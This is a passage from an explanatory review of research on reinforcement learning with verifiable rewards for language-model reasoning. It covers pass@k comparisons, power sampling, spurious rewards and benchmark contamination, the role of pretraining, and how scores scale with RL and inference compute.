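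Programming should give a cleaner comparison, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues cite Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron paper, which found that RLVR improved pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting gap on recent programming problems. Yue and colleagues tested different models on programming and found the opposite. So lucky guesses can't fully explain the disagreement.

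### Longer training

Another possibility is that the early runs were too short. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, suggested that earlier experiments had often stayed within a single subject and stopped before the model could explore properly. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning after longer training but also acknowledged some loss at large k.

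Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that training first narrows a model's range and later widens it. The model gives each possible next token a score, which it converts into a probability. In their analysis, a training step changes each score, on average, in proportion to the token's current probability multiplied by its advantage over the average choice. Training therefore has little effect on rare choices at first, even very good ones.

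Suppose a model can start a problem in three ways. A familiar approach, used 50% of the time, succeeds in 60% of attempts. A poor approach, used 49% of the time, succeeds in 10%, and a rare approach, used 1% of the time, succeeds in 95%. The average success rate is about 36%, so both the familiar and the rare approach do better than average. But the model uses the familiar one 50 times as often, so training raises its score about 20 times as much.

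The poor approach eventually disappears. If the model then uses the familiar approach 99% of the time and the rare one 1%, the average success rate is 60.35%. The familiar approach now succeeds slightly less often than that, so further training shifts probability towards the rare one.

Training can reinforce a rare approach only if the model still tries it occasionally. If the approach's probability has fallen to one in a million, an ordinary training run will probably never reward it. Yao and colleagues tested a variant of this training that learns only from below-average attempts, so it doesn't directly reinforce the solutions that already work. They report that it achieved competitive accuracy and preserved most of the base model's variety.

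Their account can explain both the losses that Yue and colleagues measured and the new patterns that *ProRL* reported. But it can't predict when a particular run will stop narrowing the model's range and start widening it, so almost any result fits, including the 450-step run that was still losing range when it ended.

### When more reliable steps become a new ability

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making individual steps more reliable can itself create a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Raising the success rate of each step to 0.7 increases this to about 0.168, although the model has not learned any new kind of step.

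To test this, they built exercises from four algebraic systems with non-standard rules, so that models couldn't rely on examples remembered from pretraining. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single-step problems and tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps. After training, the models solved multi-step problems that they couldn't solve before. Their success rates on these problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, including some single-step ones, because the training raises the average reward, which can increase even when individual skills decline.

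Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if the model fails 128 times in a row. But a model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts on the AIME, so by their standard the base model would probably get credit for this problem. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the ability is new even if they agreed on every probability.

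The choice of how many attempts to allow matters less on longer problems. If a problem has 12 independent steps, a model that gets each right with probability 0.3 succeeds about once in 1.9 million attempts. At 0.7 per step, it succeeds about once in 72. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution given enough attempts, so they restrict their claim to practical numbers of attempts. By that standard, a model that needs 1.9 million attempts lacks the ability in practice, and training that reduces the number to 72 has added it.

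RLVR therefore matters more for long solutions than the pass@k curves on school contests suggest. But the steps in a real solution aren't independent, since a model may notice an early mistake and correct it, or build on it and fail. And if a problem depends on one idea that the model almost never produces, making the other steps more reliable won't help much.

### Adding a little outside help

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give a model a few worked solutions to problems near the limit of its ability, so that it can learn from problems on which all its attempts fail. They let the model try each training problem up to 256 times and record when it first succeeds. They then select ten problems that it solves only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach. A stronger model writes the solutions, and the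 original model learns by imitating them. It then practises with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and the researchers repeat the cycle twice.

This method was tested on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. It raised average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

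This doesn't show that RLVR can extend a model's range by itself, because some of the solutions came from a teacher. It supports the distinction Yue and colleagues drew between RLVR and distillation, but with far less imitation than they considered, a few dozen worked solutions instead of DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 samples. The comparison with ordinary RLVR doesn't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of choosing better practice problems.

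### Getting more from the base model without training

If RLVR mainly makes a model favour good solutions it could already write, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce similar gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this without training, an answer key or a verifier. Its method, power sampling, raises the probability of every complete response to the fourth power and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

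Power sampling differs from the common practice of lowering the "temperature", which sharpens the choice of each token separately. For example, a solution might start with opening A, which leads to one response with probability 0.4, or opening B, which leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each. Sharpening the first token to the fourth power gives B a probability of 84%, because B's total is higher. Power sampling with the same exponent gives A a probability of 61%, because A leads to the single most probable response.

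A program can't list every possible response, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of text, and the program picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then keeps or rejects the new version, mostly by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the new and old versions. It repeats this ten times for each block of 192 tokens. On MATH500, the procedure generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

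Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the same model reached after GRPO. On a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the GRPO model, which had trained only on mathematics. Unlike GRPO, power sampling also kept the base model's range when k, the number of attempts per problem, was large. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

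Lowering the temperature alone brought the model to 69.0% on MATH500, closing two-thirds of the gap to the GRPO score. So most of the gain on this test came from making the model's choices less random, and power sampling added about 6 points. The power sampling solutions were short, averaging under 700 tokens.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems, the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy of that model that they had trained with GRPO. On the 2024 and 2025 contests, power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. It also made responses more likely to get stuck in repetition or end without an answer. On MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from GRPO across three models. This is much less than Karan and Du found, partly because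 Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from a base model already running at a lower temperature.

Zhang and colleagues then built a hybrid of the two models. At every step, the hybrid compares the two models' most probable tokens. If they match, the base model samples the next token as usual, and if they differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's token. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model. They also tested how much of the gain they could get by changing only the first word, since the trained model usually opens with "Alright".

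| AIME 2022–2025 | pass@1 (%) | Share of GRPO gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | – |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's top choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7 | 51% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's choice wherever they differ | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% |

More than a third of the gain thus required only a different first word, which looks much more like drawing out existing ability than adding new knowledge of mathematics. The rest is harder to classify. In a sample of successful hybrid responses, about three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary wording, and Zhang and colleagues found no simple rule that could replace the changes. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

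Changing a few tokens can alter the rest of a response. The hybrid's responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in power sampling, which differs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few points where the model is very uncertain about the next token. If a solution depends on several such choices, the base model may have a reasonable chance of getting each one right but only a tiny chance of getting them all right.

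At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model's large early lead was gone. The hybrid solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. Choices learned through RLVR can therefore be useful without the usual loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the hybrid found solutions the base model could never have written, because the hybrid combines two models and they tested a limited number of attempts.

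### Small models and short runs

The experiments suggest that, on school-level mathematics, RLVR mostly makes small models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and that it may make their solutions somewhat less varied. The largest model in any of these comparisons had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer.

The training runs were also short. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps. The longest run by Yue and colleagues took 450 steps and about 460,000 attempts. R1-Zero used 5.3 million attempts and a far larger base model. A larger base model can solve more problems occasionally, which gives RLVR more to reinforce, and a longer run gives rare successes more time to become common. Either difference could produce gains at large k that a small experiment would miss, although the decline over 450 steps shows that extra training can also make results worse.

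OpenAI's base models aren't available for this comparison, but DeepSeek has released both R1-Zero and the base model it was trained from. Testing both on recent problems, with a thousand attempts per problem and careful checks of the reasoning, would reveal more about today's large systems than another experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model.

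## How much depends on what the model learned in pretraining?

Reinforcement learning on a single problem doubled a small Qwen model's score on MATH500 but barely helped a Llama model. The training was the same, so the difference probably comes from what the two models had learned beforehand. Several groups have tested this by keeping the reinforcement learning fixed and changing the base model.

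### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in several separate runs on the same problems, changing only the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
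| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones, but it did much less for other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers, though rewarding correct answers still helped the OLMo 2 models.

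Part of the explanation is a habit specific to Qwen2.5-Math. Before the additional training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and made up the output, since it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Shao and colleagues got much of the same effect without additional training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

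The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem. It used code in 92% of its answers but did worse with code than without it. Nearly all of its improvement came from problems where it switched from code to ordinary language.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update. Without the limit, random rewards should push the probability up as often as down, and their effects should cancel. Past the limit, only rewards that bring the probability back have any effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A token with probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be corrected in both directions. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only be corrected upwards. Choices that the model already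 favoured therefore become more likely still. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and runs got better or worse by chance.

Rewarding correct answers also increased the use of code at first, but code then became less common as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to answers containing Python, rewarding correct answers still produced a gain, but rewarding format no longer did.

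### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. They asked models to continue each problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, without being given the full question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

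They then built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains from meaningless rewards.

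AIME scores show the same pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 contest, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 contest, which took place after the model's training data was collected, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

But the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Its answers are long decimals, and the model is much less sure of each token, so the one-sided correction has little effect. Random rewards might therefore fail there even if memory played no part in the MATH-500 gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found large gains that are hard to attribute to recalled answers. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. As long as the prompt kept its instruction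 to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Meaningless questions have no answers to memorise, so this training probably reinforced general behaviour, such as working through the steps and finishing with a number.

Some of the reported gain comes from understating the model's score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the work on one training example. In most of them, the reported score before training was well below what the same model gets in standard evaluations, and some trained models did worse than a properly measured baseline. Wu and colleagues found that one cause is the prompt format. Qwen's base models do much worse when the question is in the official chat format,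 which they never saw in pretraining, and much of the apparent gain only brings them back to the score they get without that format.

Contamination therefore explains much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, but probably not all of it, and the experiments don't allow a percentage estimate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, still treats the question as open because the studies use different prompts, limits and models. But all the leading explanations attribute the gain to something the model acquired before reinforcement learning, whether memorised answers, a habit of writing code or general mathematical strength.

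Memorization also affects the experiments that compare a base model with its trained version over many attempts. Yue and colleagues relied partly on Qwen2.5-7B and the 2024 AIME. In Wu and colleagues' audit, that model was given the first 60% of each problem's text and reproduced the rest word for word for four of the contest's 30 problems. If the base model can already solve a problem from memory, that problem can't be used to test whether training lets the model solve new ones. Memorization may also explain some of power sampling's success with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, since sharpening a model's preferences may help it recite solutions.

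### Habits that make practice pay off

Memorization can't explain why models differ on newly generated problems. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, by Gandhi and colleagues (2025), used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 5, 6 and 8 can reach 37 with 5 × 8 − 6 ÷ 2. With the same reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model improved far more than a Llama model of the same size.

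The Qwen model already showed habits that the Llama model mostly lacked. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and reasoning backwards from the target. Checking and backtracking mattered most in Countdown, where a bad start is easy to detect and little is lost by abandoning it.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small number of examples that showed them. Llama then improved much as Qwen had. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the right habits. This is strong evidence that the model needed the habits more than correct solutions. Further pretraining on mathematical text from the web, selected for these habits, had a similar effect. Gandhi and colleagues tested only small models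 on one game, and they expect other habits to help with other tasks.

Reinforcement learning seems to turn an occasional habit of the base model into a routine one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per response on AIME problems, and its GRPO-trained version wrote it 5.7 times. But inserting the word by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of letting the trained model choose where to write it, so the skill probably lies in stopping to check at the right moments.

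*OctoThinker* (2025) tried to give Llama models a better starting point for reinforcement learning, during which they tended to answer too early and then repeat themselves. The researchers first continued training the models on 200 billion tokens of high-quality text, twice the size of Olmo 3's whole mid-training. They then split the run into three branches, one with short worked reasoning, one with long reasoning and one with both. The resulting models responded much better to reinforcement learning, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* describes their performance as comparable to that of stronger Qwen base models. More mid-training generally led to better results after reinforcement learning, although long reasoning examples made the reinforcement learning less stable.

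*OctoThinker* shows that the Llama design wasn't the obstacle. It is weaker evidence about habits, because a model also learns a lot of mathematics from 200 billion tokens.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) also looked for these differences inside the network. In *Thinking Sparks!*, they compared which attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) were active in a small Qwen model before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning activated many new heads, most of which stayed active. GRPO activated heads and then dropped many of them, leaving a small set. They conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of pathways the model already has. The method is rough, though, since switching off the supposed reasoning heads in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model raised its 2024 AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

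### Small models trained from scratch

None of these experiments can show exactly what the base model had learned, because nobody outside the companies has the full pretraining data for Qwen or Llama. *On the Interplay* avoids the problem by training its own models from scratch. They have 100 million parameters and learn only from artificial arithmetic problems, so the researchers know everything in the training data.

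A program generates each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story. A problem might give the number of elephants in one valley, define the number of animals in a zoo in terms of it, and ask for a total. The same calculation can become a story about teachers in schools, so the researchers can vary the setting and the mathematics independently. They measure difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. Because the program has the value of every intermediate quantity, it can check the whole solution, and an attempt counts as correct only if every step is right, so lucky guesses have little effect.

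In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, further training raised accuracy on the first attempt but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it used. The base model already solved nearly all of these within 128 attempts, so there was little room to improve. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were just beyond what it had seen in pretraining, and it solved them only some of the time. Training on this range raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard produced no such gain.

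This could explain why results on real models conflict. School mathematics is well covered in pretraining, so a base model given enough attempts can usually match its trained version. On problems slightly beyond what the model has practised, the same training can extend what it can do. In this experiment, however, the model only learned to carry out longer chains of familiar operations, and no problem required a new kind of step.

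### How much exposure is enough

Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data covered a particular setting. The data for that setting included only the simplest problems, with two operations, while the data for another setting included problems of every length, from 2 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every level of difficulty.

When the second setting was absent from pretraining or made up only 0.1% of it, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skill to that setting, even though half of the practice problems came from it. When the setting made up 1% of pretraining, the skill transferred to problems with as many as 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. On the longer problems, the models also produced solution structures unlike those they had seen in the familiar setting.

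There might be a threshold because GRPO needs successful attempts to learn from. The run used 200,000 practice problems, which makes 1.2 million attempts at six per problem, the number the researchers use to calculate compute. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would produce about 1,200 successes, while one that succeeds once in ten million would most likely produce none.

The 1% figure shouldn't be applied directly to commercial models. In this experiment, 1% was roughly 100 million tokens, but 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be 55 billion, more than most branches of mathematics could supply. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters, and a larger model may learn more from each example.

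The researchers also divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems in that range. For the longest problems, spending most of the compute on reinforcement learning worked better, but combining it with mid-training still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

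### Knowing the steps but not the route

These results don't show what a model has to learn in pretraining. Knowing each step of a solution may be enough, or the model may also need to have put the steps together at least occasionally.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) measures how often a base model produces a complete correct solution and how reliably it performs each step when given that step alone. If both are high, reinforcement learning only has to make good solutions more common. If the model performs the steps reliably but rarely produces a complete solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't perform some of the steps, it probably needs more supervised training first.

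Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some versions performed every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training and so never received a reward. With a modest number of examples of combined steps, they succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. In earlier work that Qu describes, Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately and found that reinforcement learning could teach them to apply one after the other. The two results are compatible if Yuan's models sometimes produced the right combination by chance.

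*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that when a third of the basic operations were removed, reinforcement learning on the others didn't recover them. Adding them back as isolated exercises didn't carry over well to longer problems, but adding them back inside multi-step examples restored much of the performance.

Results on existing models vary more. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained Qwen, OLMo and Llama models on either single skills, such as inserting a number into a list, or tasks that combine several. Training on combined tasks generally improved performance on both kinds, but training on single skills didn't reliably help with the combined tasks. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, training on single steps was enough to improve performance on multi-step algebra problems, perhaps because their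 steps were easier to combine.

A high score before reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to the score afterwards. Qu cites Kang and colleagues, who found that models with better results after supervised fine-tuning could end up worse after identical reinforcement learning. How often a model succeeds over many attempts predicted the final score much better. A model that has learned one good way to answer may score well but still have little variety for reinforcement learning to select from.

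### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model for chat, is the closest thing to such an experiment at commercial scale. OpenAI greatly expanded pretraining but didn't train the model to reason at length before answering. It did fine-tune the model and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, so GPT-4.5 isn't a base model.

OpenAI's announcement compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

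| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions (%) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |

GPT-4.5 closed about two-thirds of the gap between the other two models on the science questions and about a third on the contest problems. More pretraining clearly improved performance in mathematics, but it helped more on questions that depend heavily on broad knowledge. A small model with reasoning training still did far better than GPT-4.5 on problems that need a long chain of correct steps.

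The comparison can't show how much of that lead came from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed o3-mini's base model or training data, and o3-mini wrote far more text before each answer. The 2024 AIME problems had been public for a year by then, so contamination could have affected any of the three scores.

It also doesn't show that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. Judging that would require the same model with reasoning training added, and OpenAI didn't release one alongside GPT-4.5. Experiments on small models suggest that adding it could make a large difference. In *On the Interplay*, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no gain in an unfamiliar setting after one pretraining run, but a gain of up to 60 points after another in which about 1% of the text was different. That gain depended on both stages. Pretraining supplied the basic operations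 and the first few successes, and reinforcement learning turned them into a dependable method for much longer problems.

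## How much comes from spending more compute, in training and while answering?

The experiments on small models leave out the amount of computation, which is what developers increased most after 2024. A developer can use more computation once, by running reinforcement learning for longer, or on every question, by having the model reason for longer. The two are linked because reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make use of long reasoning.

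### How scores rise with reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how this training pays off. In most of their runs they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these, and every 100 steps they had the model attempt each one 16 times. The share of correct attempts followed an S-shaped curve:

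pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, a model's score starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, and B is 1. After M units of compute, it scores 0.40. Tripling the compute three times raises the score to 0.50, then 0.56, then just under 0.59, with each tripling adding less than the one before.

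Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run. The results from the second half were close to the prediction. They did the same for a larger model, using the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict its progress up to 45,000.

The ceiling depended on details of the recipe, including the numerical precision of the model's last layer. During training, one program generates the attempts and another updates the parameters, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule uses ratios of these probabilities, so even small differences can distort the update. Switching the last layer to 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's rule for limiting updates with either of two newer rules also raised the ceiling considerably. Larger batches and longer responses slowed progress at first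 but raised the ceiling.

Other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. For example, sending each update straight to the program that generates the attempts kept the GPUs busier, and training reached about the same level with less compute. Khatri and colleagues also compared different ways of dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, as well as not dividing it at all, and found little difference.

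The distinction between the two kinds of choice isn't firm. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into one recipe, then undid them one at a time. Undoing any one of them hardly changed the ceiling, and even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. These improvements overlap, much like the pretraining improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so the gain from each depends on what else is in the recipe.

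The fitted curves still help to separate the effects of scaling and method. If the curve for the less precise version is right, no amount of extra training would have raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, so that gain came from the method. But the ceiling applies only to one model and one set of problems. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher ceiling, so a bigger base model can raise a limit that more reinforcement learning can't.

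The ceiling is also hard to observe directly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve usually flattens only late in training, well beyond what most research groups can afford. Before then, a simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fits about as well. In mathematics, both formulas gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but their predictions were less reliable in coding and planning. That range is enough to plan the next training run, but neither formula has a record of predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute.

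### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Developers disclose little about how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Olmo 3.1 was produced by extending an earlier reinforcement learning run for three weeks, and the extension alone used about 12% as much GPU time as pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, but it hasn't published totals.

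xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the highest reported share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces a chart from the July 2025 launch of xAI's Grok 4, which suggests that the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached this point but were probably close.

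Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly because it started so small. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. By contrast, making pretraining ten times larger would have multiplied most of the cost of a model like GPT-4.5 by ten from the start.

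Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. He starts from the two plots that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in the compute used while answering raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute.

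Later models fit the same pattern. OpenAI's training curves for o1 and o3 show scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. o3, which was trained with roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, also matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. OpenAI probably improved other things between the two models, so some of that saving may not come from reinforcement learning.

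*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution, noting that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

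The estimate depends heavily on that slope. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. At 30 points it takes two, or 100 times, which would match Ord's figure for spending more while answering. OpenAI has had good reason to improve its training algorithms since o3, so the original curves may not describe its models in late 2026 well.

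### Better reasoning or just more of it

A reasoning model usually writes far more than its base model, so its higher score may come from the extra text. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of the gain does. He used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and assumed that its base was the earlier Claude model that users call Sonnet 3.6.

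Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. He then compared the base model's score with the line at the same number of tokens. He attributed the difference to better reasoning and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from greater length (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
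| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

An earlier analysis of the same models by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed only about half of the gain to length. They compared the base model with the reasoning model with its separate thinking stage switched off. Even then, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the base model, so their comparison counted some of the effect of length as better reasoning. Ord's method corrects for this.

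Ord's percentages depend on the order in which he adds the two causes, just as in the invented table of scale and RLVR. He adds training first, at the base model's short length, and length second. If the base model would have gained nothing from writing 30 times as much, adding length first would credit length with 0 points on the MATH test and training with all 34. Averaging the two orders would then give length 14 points and training 20, so length's share would fall from 82% to 41%.

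Assuming that a base model gains nothing from extra compute is too harsh, since it can answer several times and choose the most common answer. The share of the improvement that comes from longer answers therefore probably lies somewhere in between. Ord says that training unlocked the longer reasoning, but his data show that users have to pay for a longer answer to get most of the improvement, at least with this early reasoning model.

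Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three.

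Cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in other work, as Epoch AI acknowledges, especially if they learned by imitating a larger model. Falling prices are also consistent with Ord's argument about the frontier, because the first model to solve a new kind of problem may need an expensive run even if its successor solves the same problem cheaply a year later.

Longer tasks also need more tokens because there is more to do. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes comparing a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. On this view, a gain comes from spending more only if the ratio of model cost to human cost rises. Redwood measured task length by how long a person would take, and found that at the length each leading model completes half the time, the ratio hadn't risen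 from one model to the next. Capping the spending per task at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in task length.

That is good evidence that recent models do more than run for longer. The same measure is hard to apply to an open mathematical problem, though, because nobody knows how much work a human would need to solve it.

### What repetition can do

The simplest form of persistence is to try again from the beginning. If each independent attempt has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, known as the pass@k formula. If p is one in ten thousand, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If p is one in a hundred million, that chance falls to 0.01%, and a developer would need about 69 million attempts for an even chance.

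A developer usually can't tell in advance which case applies, because in both the developer sees only failures. Training can move a problem from one case to the other. If it raises p from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand, that helps as much as making 10,000 times as many attempts.

Repetition can still produce the smooth curves that developers publish. A test might have equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in ten attempts, once in a hundred, once in a thousand, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts would then let the model solve roughly one more group, so the score would rise in roughly equal steps. This looks like a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that OpenAI's chart for o1 can't show how much the model improves on brute-force repetition, although it probably does.

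### Why cooperating agents do better

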